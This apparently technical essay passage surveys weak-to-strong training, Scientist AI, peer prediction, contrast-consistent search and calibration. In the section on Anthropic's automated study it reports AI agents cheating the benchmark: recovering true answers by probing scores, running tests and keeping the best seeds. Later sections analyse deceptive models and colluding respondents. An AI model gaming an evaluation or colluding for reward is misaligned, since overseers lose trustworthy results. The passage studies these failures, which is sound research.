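Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose the three reviewers have the same training, so they all spot the same 180 of the 900 bugs. Each still has a detection rate of 0.20 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, but they now agree on almost everything they flag. The three equations then imply that only 18% of the programs have bugs and that the reviewers catch more than 99% of them. The hidden property the calculation has found is whether a program looks buggy to these reviewers, rather than whether it has a bug. Adding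 AI supervisors may not help much, given the evidence from Goel and colleagues that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

A developer can also use opinions from a source other than the supervisor, such as the student's beliefs before fine-tuning. In the mixed batch, the reviewer flags 18.5% of the programs where the student's belief is 0.9 and 6.5% of those where it is 0.1. If the beliefs are calibrated, 0.9a + 0.1b = 0.185 and 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.065, so a = 0.20 and b = 0.05.

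Bayes' rule can then combine the student's belief with each label. For a program with p = 0.9, a "clean" label lowers the probability of a bug only to 0.88, and a "bug" label raises it to 0.97. These updated probabilities, weighted by how often each label occurs, average exactly 0.9. They are therefore an unbiased proxy, and a proper loss on them rewards honesty. This depends on the initial beliefs being right.

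### Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong study

AI agents made one of the best-documented attempts to train a student this way. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weak model's supervision. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, vague starting direction, and they all shared a forum for findings. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and sent predictions to a server that returned their PGR.

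The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. The three yes-or-no tasks were choosing the better of two chat replies, checking solutions to maths problems, and checking computer programs. The agents developed their methods on the chat task. Some of its test questions came from the same sources as the training data (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3), and the rest came from two other benchmarks.

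For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- training on all the weak labels;
- training only on the confident ones;
- eliciting answers from the student without labels;
- training the student to write critiques that help its supervisor.

The human researchers' best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without separate starting directions soon settled on similar ideas, though they still nearly tripled the human result.

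One of the methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, fits an error model by expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard technique that alternates between estimating hidden values and refitting a model to them:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several differently worded prompts and both orders of the replies. The average gap between its log probabilities for the two answers gives an initial belief.
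2. Record four features of each question: the supervisor's confidence, the student's average gap, how much that gap varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. Fit the supervisor's error rates as functions of these features, choosing the functions that make the actual weak labels most probable.
4. Use Bayes' rule to combine the initial belief with the weak label, and adjust how extreme the resulting soft labels are.
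5. Train the student on these soft labels, refit the error rates using the student's new predictions, and recalculate the labels. Do this twice.

In the error model, the supervisor's error rates depend on the question only through four features, and each question has only one weak label. The student's initial belief therefore has to supply the missing information. If the fitted error rates imply that the supervisor is unreliable on a question, the new label returns to the student's initial belief.

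This outcome is good for the student that starts at 0.9 and is right, but bad for the student that misreads a library function and gives 1,000 clean programs a 0.9 probability of having a bug. The reviewer flags only 50 of those programs. A reviewer who flags 5% of all programs, buggy or clean, would produce the same labels. With those error rates, a label carries no information about whether a program has a bug, so the student would keep its wrong belief, as it could under the confidence loss.

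A second method reached 0.93 with less reliance on the labels. It trains a probe on the student's activations by contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, and uses the weak labels only to decide which end of the probe's scale means "better". The student then trains with much less weight on examples where the probe and the supervisor disagree. After one pass over the examples, the method tries small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that make the student's answers confident, and consistent when the two replies swap places. The final prediction combines 16 separately trained students.

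The agents also found many ways to cheat. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On programming, agents ran the programs against tests, or grouped solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were usually right. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others found the true answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected, and says they don't invalidate the results.

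Even the honest entries used information that a real developer wouldn't have. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they chose between methods for hundreds of hours using scores calculated from the true answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set effectively became a validation set. The score of 0.97 shows that the student had almost all the necessary knowledge and that some training method could bring it out. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could find that method from weak labels alone. A high PGR also doesn't show that the students' probabilities were honest.

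Results on new tasks were mixed. With only retuning, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming, the latter about double the human baseline. Another method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on programming. It relied on the student's initial predictions, which were poor on programming.

Wen and colleagues tried the EM method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which chat replies people find helpful. (Anthropic's announcement calls the method it tested the agents' "most effective", but the EM method scored well below the best.) Accuracy improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the first step, where the model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They asked the model only for a one-word choice between A and B, and suspect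 that letting it reason first would work better. The result fits the mathematics, since an error model can't recover a belief without reliable information besides the labels.

### Statements of fact and statements that somebody made

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a design called Scientist AI that treats the truth as hidden throughout a model's training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) first described it as a model that keeps track of many competing theories and favours simple ones that fit the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for the central component, the Predictor, and gives a mathematical argument for its safety, but doesn't present a trained system.

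The Predictor takes a statement and some context, and outputs the probability that the statement is true. Before training, a process called epistemic contextualisation sorts all the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, outputs of computer programs and proved results become factual statements. Almost everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. For instance, the data would state that the Flat Earth Society published the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards in 2025, without asserting that the claim is true.

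An ordinary training example in the code-review case pairs a program with the answer "clean". Contextualisation would turn this into "the reviewer labelled this program clean", which is true even if the program has a bug. The Predictor can then honestly give a probability of 0.185 that the reviewer flags the program and 0.9 that it has a bug.

The labels directly score only the first answer. To train the second, the design treats the truth of each claim as a latent variable, a quantity that is not in the data but helps to explain it. Whenever the Predictor has to account for somebody's claim, a second model, the Explainer, must include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations. The Predictor gives that explanation a probability, and training adjusts the probability according to how well it helps to predict what people said.

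This is essentially forward correction with error rates that the model learns itself, so the same identifiability problem arises. The Predictor could reach 0.185 by combining a belief of 0.9 with a poor reviewer, or a belief of 0.185 with a perfect one. Bengio and colleagues rely on all three kinds of extra information to rule out the second possibility. Factual records provide verified answers, and claims from many people, in different words and languages, provide multiple supervisors. A prior that favours short explanations also helps, because one fact about a chemical compound can explain the claims about it in hundreds of papers.

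The argument is plausible where sources disagree, because a variable that means "the claim is true" can't match all of them. It is weaker where they share an error, like the three reviewers who miss the same bugs. A latent variable that means "people like this would believe it" may then explain the claims just as well. Bengio and colleagues expect the truth to explain them better, because the state of the world usually causes beliefs and because a variable with a distorted meaning would fit the rest of the data badly. They list this as an assumption that needs testing. It resembles the older hope that honest answers are simpler than imitation, to which Christiano and colleagues described counterexamples.

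### What the safety argument assumes and proves

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that is zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else. Such a loss rewards honesty in the sense of agreement with the posterior, but the posterior can be wrong if the prior is bad or the data are too few. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a model of this size, so a real Predictor would only approximate it.

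The loss also mustn't depend on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains why with the example of a footballer playing for Brazil who wants to predict the result of the match. The player can be sure of being right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A Predictor trained only on a fixed set of past data gets no reward for influencing events. The requirement also excludes training on users' approval, which rewards telling people what they want to hear.

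Bengio and colleagues prove that, as training continues, the Predictor will almost never answer a question confidently when the posterior is uncertain. The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people ask, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. A further assumption is that a statement such as "this program has a bug" keeps its ordinary meaning inside the Predictor.

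The safety theorem concerns a Predictor that also acts as its own guardrail. It estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of some specified harm, and the system withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it would still raise the risk of that harm above a set limit. The theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

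If all possible Predictors are grouped by loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is a few lines of algebra, but nobody can calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many separate mistakes in the same direction. In one illustration, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

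The mistakes wouldn't be independent if they had a common cause. For example, a Predictor that interpreted "this is harmful" as "people would recognise this as harmful" would misjudge every harm that people overlook. Its loss would be higher than the posterior's, but the theorem covers it only if such Predictors are also rare among those with a similar loss. The argument that C is small is that training never rewards dangerous behaviour directly, so any tendency towards it would have to be accidental. Bengio and colleagues say that a search for dangerous Predictors could disprove, but not confirm, that R is small. The theorem doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data.

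### How far this elicits latent knowledge

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, conceded that the design does not fully solve eliciting latent knowledge. He described the Predictor as sorting statements into true, false and unknown. In the worst case, it would label a statement unknown that its latent knowledge could settle, perhaps because it had learned to confirm only what people could work out for themselves. But he argued that, given enough data and computing power, people could trust it whenever it was confident.

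That may be enough for safety decisions. If the diamond vault's Predictor couldn't rule out that a plan would let a thief in, the operators could reject the plan. They would reject some good plans this way, but they would keep the diamond. For uncertain events, Bengio would ask whether the probability of harm lies within a given range, which has a definite answer under the posterior.

The Explainer has to put its reasons into words, and training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion. But in the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues similarly concede that some of the Predictor's knowledge may be impossible to express in language. They argue that their safety theorem holds even if this problem isn't fully solved, because a Predictor that used such knowledge to cause harm would still have to make many coordinated errors.

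Withholding knowledge is the milder of the two possible failures. The other is a human simulator, which would confidently report that the diamond was safe, and only the assumptions about meaning rule that out. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of a latent variable might stop matching the words that describe it. He had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested checking the Predictor's understanding of such statements against an ordinary language model's.

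## Rewards built from other models' answers and from self-consistency

A developer who knows too little about the supervisor's errors to correct for them could replace the supervisor's labels in the loss with other models' answers, or with the student's own answers to related questions. Researchers have tried both methods, which reward answers for being consistent with each other. They hope that true answers will be the most consistent, because respondents who each know something about the truth will tend to agree, and because true statements don't contradict each other.

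### Scoring a report by what it predicts

A website that collects product reviews usually can't check whether a reviewer liked the product. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction, a way to reward honest reviews without this check.

Paying reviewers to agree with each other can lead them to misreport their experiences. Suppose half of all products are good, and a buyer has a good experience with 85% of the good products and 45% of the bad ones. After a bad experience, a buyer should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one, so a reward for agreement would lead this buyer to report a good experience.

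Miller and colleagues instead score the prediction that a review implies. A central system uses a buyer's report to calculate the probability that another buyer will report a good experience, then applies a strictly proper score to that probability. The probability is 0.54 if the buyer reports a bad experience and 0.71 if the buyer reports a good one. A buyer who had a bad experience has an expected log score of −0.69 for reporting it and −0.75 for reporting a good one. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no buyer can expect a better score by changing strategy while everyone else stays honest.

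Some other equilibria give higher scores than honesty. If every buyer always reports a good experience, each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when every buyer is honest. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) confirms that honesty typically isn't the highest-scoring equilibrium of the original method. For settings with only two possible signals, it also shows how to change the method so that honesty scores highest.

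### The Bayesian truth serum

The central system needs to know how often good and bad products please their buyers. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), Dražen Prelec found a way to do without this information. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how other people will answer. The score for an answer is

ln(share of people who gave it ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is geometric. A second score rewards accurate predictions. An answer therefore does well if it turns out to be more common than people expected, even if most people gave a different one.

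This can overcome a wrong majority. Suppose many reviewers, all with the code reviewer's error rates, independently check the same program. They know these rates and know that half of all programs have a subtle bug. A reviewer who spots a problem should predict that 17% of the others will flag the program, and one who spots nothing should predict 12%.

| | Program with a bug | Clean program |
|---|---|---|
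| Share of reviewers who flag it | 20% | 5% |
| Average predicted share | 12.7% | 12.1% |
| Score for answering "bug" | +0.45 | −0.88 |
| Score for answering "clean" | −0.08 | +0.08 |

Four in five reviewers miss the bug, but those who spot it get the higher score. This works only if the reviewers understand their own weaknesses and make their errors independently. According to *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016), Prelec's guarantee also requires an infinite number of respondents. Researchers have applied the idea to subjects including chess, medical diagnosis, artistic judgement and political forecasting (MIT, *bayesian truth serum*).

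### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model in place of the central system. One model's answer, the source, is the answer to be scored. Another model's answer to the same question is the target. A third model, the expert, tries to predict the target, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source's score is

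ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

An answer gets a positive score if it raises the probability the expert assigns to the target's answer. The method doesn't require ground-truth answers, and the expert can be much weaker than the models it helps score.

Suppose the expert starts at 50% on each yes-or-no question, and the two respondents, the source and the target, are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The source scores ln(0.68 ÷ 0.5) = 0.31 when they agree and ln(0.32 ÷ 0.5) = −0.45 when they disagree. The table shows the source's average score if the target is honest and the expert expects both to be honest.

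| Source's strategy | Average score in nats |
|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 0.066 |
| Answers at random | −0.069 |
| Always gives the opposite answer | −0.205 |

The incentive theorem covers any number of respondents and experts. It assumes that each respondent has a personal answer and that everyone shares a prior, meaning they agree on how probable each combination of personal answers is. It is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for every respondent to report its personal answer and every expert to report its true probabilities, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff.

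The proof uses the fact that a respondent's average honest score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, a measure of how much each reveals about the other. Respondents can't raise this score by altering their personal answers, because altering an answer can't add information. But a dishonest strategy can tie with honesty. If both respondents always give the opposite of their personal answer and the expert knows this, they still average 0.066. The theorem's claim about payoffs holds only for respondents, although its wording includes experts. An expert would score best if every respondent always gave the same answer, because it could then predict them perfectly.

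Models trained on different data won't share a prior, so Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for respondents and experts whose priors are independent draws from a common distribution. It uses a slightly different score, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. Let I₀ limit how strongly one respondent's answer can bear on another's, and let L₀ limit how far two priors can differ, both measured in nats. With n respondents and m experts, if m and n are both at least

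(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers, then with probability 1 − δ nobody can gain more than ε by departing from honesty. This version doesn't promise that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium. The required numbers are also large. For yes-or-no questions with I₀ + L₀ = 1, a 5% chance of failure and ε = 0.01, the formula asks for about 7,900 respondents and as many experts. The main experiments used four respondents and one expert, so their results have to stand on their own.

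### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues damaged a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to repair it using peer prediction. Four copies of Llama 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 subject areas, and the only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers, increasing the probability of the high-scoring answer in each pair relative to the low-scoring one.

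This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on grades from a judge model, which rates each answer directly, recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The result is impressive for such a small expert, but the damaged model had probably kept most of its knowledge, so it mainly had to stop giving false answers.

The researchers also tested how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the respondents were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a strong expert can work out many answers without the source, so the source's answer makes little difference to its predictions. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a false answer makes its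 prediction worse and earns a much lower score.

The trend was similar in the test closest to real training, which used a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being instructed to deceive. But the pattern wasn't uniform. An expert with 7 billion parameters scored the honest answer higher 81% of the time when the respondents had 1.5 billion, while an expert with 3 billion did so only 44% of the time when the respondents had 7 billion.

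A low deception score also doesn't mean that an answer is correct. The next table shows how the scores correlated with correctness for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
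| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are usually low. Correlations between average scores and average accuracy were much higher in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but not in the humanities (0.02) or general knowledge (−0.56). Peer prediction seems to work best where an answer comes with reasoning that helps predict other people's reasoning.

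The evidence is better for using such scores to choose among people. Wang and colleagues tried five peer prediction scores, including the surrogate and proxy scores, for picking out good forecasters. All five improved the combined forecast, with no significant difference between them. But those forecasters weren't adjusting their answers to raise their scores, whereas training would adjust a model's answers to raise its score.

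### When a student knows the target's blind spots

The theorem assumes that each respondent has one piece of private information, its own answer, and covers only strategies that alter that answer. A student that can predict its supervisor has a second piece of information, which matters most if the supervisor's verdict is the target.

Suppose half of all programs are clean, a quarter have an obvious bug and a quarter have a subtle one. The reviewer flags 95% of the obvious bugs, 20% of the subtle bugs and 5% of the clean programs. The student can tell all three kinds apart, but may answer only "bug" or "clean". An expert that expects the student to be honest predicts a 57.5% chance that the reviewer flags the program if the student answers "bug", 5% if it answers "clean" and 31% without an answer. For a program with a subtle bug, the student scores −0.26 on average if it answers "bug" and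 −0.11 if it answers "clean". The student therefore scores higher by giving the false answer, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

Miller and colleagues foresaw this problem. They describe an economist on a grant panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal, and compare such a reviewer to a "Yes Man" who says what the boss wants to hear. They suggest asking reviewers for more information, such as separate judgments of quality from each discipline's point of view. Asking for more information also works here. If the student can answer "there is a subtle bug" and the expert understands what that implies, the student averages +0.03, more than with either short answer. This is a good reason to let models answer at length, as Qiu and colleagues did.

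Short answers can cause problems even without a second piece of information. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies respondents who observe a number but can only report "high" or "low", just as a student with a belief of 0.9 may have to answer yes or no. They answer "high" when the number exceeds a threshold. Only certain thresholds are equilibria, and these depend on the scoring method, so "yes" may not mean what the developer intended.

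### When two students share the supervisor's label

Longer answers don't solve the problem when two respondents can coordinate. Suppose the two respondents from the earlier example can also predict the supervisor's label perfectly, while the expert gives each label a probability of 50%. If both report the label and the expert learns to expect this, the source's answer reveals the target's with certainty. The source then scores

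ln 1 − ln 0.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69,

about ten times what honesty earns. Reporting the label is also an equilibrium, because a respondent that switched to the truth would become a worse predictor of the other.

The gain is smaller when one label is much more common than the other. In the mixed batch, the original reviewer flags only one program in eight. An expert that knows this is less uncertain about each verdict, so coordinating on the reviewer's verdicts earns 0.38, still almost six times 0.066.

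This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumption about private information excludes the case. A respondent can't turn its personal answer into the supervisor's label when the label depends on something else. One could try to restore the assumption by counting the belief and the label together as the personal answer. Respondents would then earn the most by reporting both. But two respondents would earn just as much if they both swapped the two parts, so you can't tell from the score which part answers "is there a bug?"

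Gao and colleagues prove that this difficulty affects every method that calculates rewards from the respondents' reports alone, without knowing in advance how the signals are distributed. For each such method, there is a situation in which the honest equilibrium isn't better for everyone than every other equilibrium. If the useful signal takes effort to obtain and another signal is free, there is a situation in which everyone strictly prefers the free one. Their example is students grading each other's essays, who could agree on a grade by glancing at the length or counting grammatical mistakes. The proof swaps the roles of two signals so that the one the method rewards more is the unwanted one.

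The assumption of a single private signal looks doubtful for language models. Copies of one model have the same knowledge of people, so if one can predict the supervisor, so can the others. Unrelated models may also share enough of this knowledge, since they learn from much of the same text. The capability gap that helps to expose individual lies also increases the reward for this kind of coordination, because the score rewards whatever the respondents share and the expert lacks. A stronger expert would reduce the gain, but in the example with evenly split labels, it would have to predict the label with about 99% confidence before coordinating on the label scored no better than honesty.

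Whether training would lead both respondents to report the shared label depends on where they start. Suppose the label comes from the mild supervisor, who is right 70% of the time, and both respondents begin by answering honestly. If only one switches to reporting the label, its average score falls from 0.066 to 0.021, so peer prediction would tend to keep honest models honest. Students already trained on the supervisor's labels would start at the equilibrium where both report the label, and the same score would tend to keep them there.

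The experiments provide little evidence about this case, because the deceptive models made up falsehoods instead of copying a common source. A partial test varied how many of the four respondents were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception earned more reward than honesty once two respondents were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honesty still earned more with two deceptive respondents, and the results with three were mixed. Qiu and colleagues say that protection against collusion needs further research.

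Gao and colleagues recommend checking some of the answers against a trusted source, such as a teaching assistant. They compare adding random checks to peer prediction with giving a fixed reward for every unchecked answer. They prove that the fixed reward requires no more checks than any of the peer prediction methods they examined, and often gives a stronger guarantee, since honesty is then best whatever the other respondents do. In fine-tuning, this would mean applying a proper loss to the verified answers and ignoring the rest. The student's best report would then be its belief, but it would learn only from the verified answers.

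### Consistency under negation

A student's answers can also be checked against each other. If the student gives "cats are mammals" a probability of 0.9, it should give "cats are not mammals" 0.1. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) turned this constraint into a training loss called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. One of the methods that Anthropic's automated researchers devised relies on CCS.

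The method writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's internal activations for both versions. It normalises the two sets of activations separately, so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives a probability u that the "Yes" version is true and v that the "No" version is true, and training minimises

(u − (1 − v))² + min(u, v)².

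The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second rules out the easy solution of always answering 0.5.

| Probe's outputs | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.5, v = 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| u = 0, v = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u = 0.9, v = 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| u = 1, v = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show that this loss doesn't reward calibration. A model whose belief is 0.9 gets a lower loss if the probe reports certainty.

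The more serious problem is that many properties besides truth are consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. It outputs u = 1 and v = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The property could be whether the reviewer would flag this program, or whether the question has an even number of letters. They also prove that, with a symmetrical version of the loss, any probe can be changed to give any other set of yes-or-no answers without changing its loss.

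These proofs don't show which property training will find. A probe that takes a weighted sum of activations can't express every property, and it will tend to pick up whichever one stands out most. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, the CCS probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes distinguished the two words perfectly.

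Another experiment is closer to imitation. The prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert whom everyone copies, and then attributed a randomly chosen opinion of the review to her. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's views in general terms and left the model to infer how they applied. Almost half of the CCS probes then learned Alice's answers on the topic her views covered. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

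These are strong counterexamples to the claim that CCS reliably finds knowledge, but weaker evidence about how often it would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the prompts to make the wrong property stand out.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, apply a similar idea to a whole set of answers. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for the labels that a pretrained model finds easiest to predict from one another. The score for a set of labels is

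α × (sum of ln P(label | question, all other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Contradictions are simple, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct, or preferring reply A to B and also B to A. This part is needed because giving every example the same label would make the labels very predictable.

Testing every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

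1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds likeliest, given the labels so far.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

The developers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels. The resulting model did as well as one trained on true answers on grade-school maths and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It did better than a model trained on crowdworkers' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies.

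Wen and colleagues also chose a task at which models are much better than people: guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model reached 80% with internal coherence maximisation, the same as with true labels, but did much worse when given the human labels. This result is encouraging because the task is close to the situation of a student that knows more than its supervisor.

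They then trained a version of Claude Sonnet 4 as an assistant, using a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled this way. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they measure agreement with that model's preferences, which may differ from the truth.

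The method can find only concepts that the model has already learned. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this. It treats coherence as favouring answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model, and proves that self-improvement works when that model closely approximates the process that generates the right answers. By that account, the supervision comes from the text used in pretraining.

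### Simulated people are consistent too

A pretrained model can predict many writers, most of whom hold fairly consistent opinions, so a loss that rewards consistency can reward the model for reporting a simulated writer's opinions instead of its own beliefs. Training on human labels has the same problem with the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future methods will also struggle to distinguish what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know.

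Internal coherence maximisation favours whichever concept makes the labels most predictable. Suppose the student is 90% sure of the true answer for each of 100 programs, but can predict a very consistent reviewer's verdict with 99% confidence. Labelling the programs with the answers the student thinks are more likely true gives a total log probability of 100 × ln 0.9 ≈ −10.5. Labelling them as the reviewer would gives 100 × ln 0.99 ≈ −1.0. Neither set contains a contradiction, so the method selects the reviewer's labels because their total is higher. The original code reviewer's verdicts are much harder to predict, but the verdicts of a person who judges programs by one crude rule could easily be more predictable than the true answers.

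The wording of the question may help, since asking whether a claim is true makes truth a natural concept for the model to use. The result on TruthfulQA also counts against the objection, because the labels found by Wen and colleagues worked as well as true ones on questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. But pretraining text probably also contains corrections of those misconceptions, so this is an easier test than a question no person can answer.

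One reply to the objection is to include questions on which the model has an opinion but people would not. A simulated person's answer to these would be about 0.5, with a CCS loss of 0.25, while a belief of 0.9 would have a loss of only 0.01. If the developer chose the questions well, this could distinguish the model's beliefs from the simulated person's. It wouldn't exclude a probe that gives the human opinion where there is one and the model's belief everywhere else. Such a probe would still repeat every confident human mistake, including the code reviewer's verdict that a program with a subtle bug is clean.

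Another response is to remove distractions before training the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that more than one direction in the activations can satisfy the CCS loss, and normalises groups of similar activations separately. This is a reasonable way to remove the effect of an irrelevant word such as "Banana". It is less promising when the probe might find a simulated person's opinions instead of the truth, because those opinions concern the same questions and usually agree with the truth.

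Later tests of mutual predictability have had mixed results. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* extended the measure to answers of any length and found that it correlated strongly with models' rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. Pretrained models without further tuning were best at measuring it, and larger ones did better, whereas larger chat models did worse. But people's votes are a form of supervision, so the correlation can't separate truth from what people like to read. Training on one measure of truth-seeking had no benefit or did harm on another about half the time, and training on other measures never improved accuracy on forecasting questions, where the true answer is eventually known from events.

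## Calibration after fine-tuning

Most of the losses and rewards discussed so far aim to make the student answer correctly. People who act on its answers also need to know how much to trust them. Fine-tuning can mislead them about this, because a student that is perfectly calibrated to its supervisor's labels can still be badly calibrated to the truth.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts a model's answers into groups, usually ten, by stated probability and finds each group's gap between the average stated probability and the actual frequency. ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size. In the mixed batch of programs, a student trained with the log loss on the code reviewer's labels reports 0.185 where its belief is 0.9 and 0.065 where its belief is 0.1. Its ECE is 0 against the labels and 0.375 against the true answers. With the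 mild supervisor, the ECE against the true answers is 0.24, even though the student's yes-or-no answers are as accurate as its beliefs allow.

A low ECE isn't enough by itself. Half of the programs in this batch have bugs, so a student that reports 0.5 for every program also has an ECE of 0, even though its reports don't distinguish the programs with bugs from those without.

### How much calibration a student inherits

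A supervisor that gives soft labels has a calibration of its own. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask how much of it the student inherits. Let D be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the supervisor's soft labels to the student's reports, which is what ordinary training reduces. For yes-or-no questions, their two bounds amount to

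difference between the student's error and the supervisor's ≤ C√D

difference between the student's ECE and the supervisor's ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)),

where "error" means extra log loss on the true answers and C is a constant. If training drives D to zero, the student ends up with its supervisor's error and its supervisor's calibration. To do better it has to keep disagreeing with the supervisor, which the loss penalises.

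The calibration bound is loose. A disagreement of only 0.01 nats allows the two ECEs to differ by 0.10, which is more than the ECE of some models in the experiments.

The bound also needs a condition that the theorem leaves out. Suppose a supervisor gives every program a 0.5 probability of having a bug, and half of them do, so the supervisor is perfectly calibrated. A student reports 0.51 for each buggy program and 0.49 for each clean one. D is about 0.0002, so the formula limits the student's ECE to 0.014. But every program at 0.51 has a bug and no program at 0.49 does, so the student's ECE is 0.49. The bound holds if both models group the questions in the same way, meaning that any two questions that get the same report from one model also get the same report from the other.

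A student that knows more than its supervisor will usually break this condition, so it can be poorly calibrated even when its supervisor is well calibrated. The code reviewer's calibrated soft labels, 0.8 and 0.46, train the student to report 0.52 and 0.48 in the mixed batch. The supervisor's ECE is 0, and the formula would limit the student's ECE to 0.16, but the student's ECE is 0.38.

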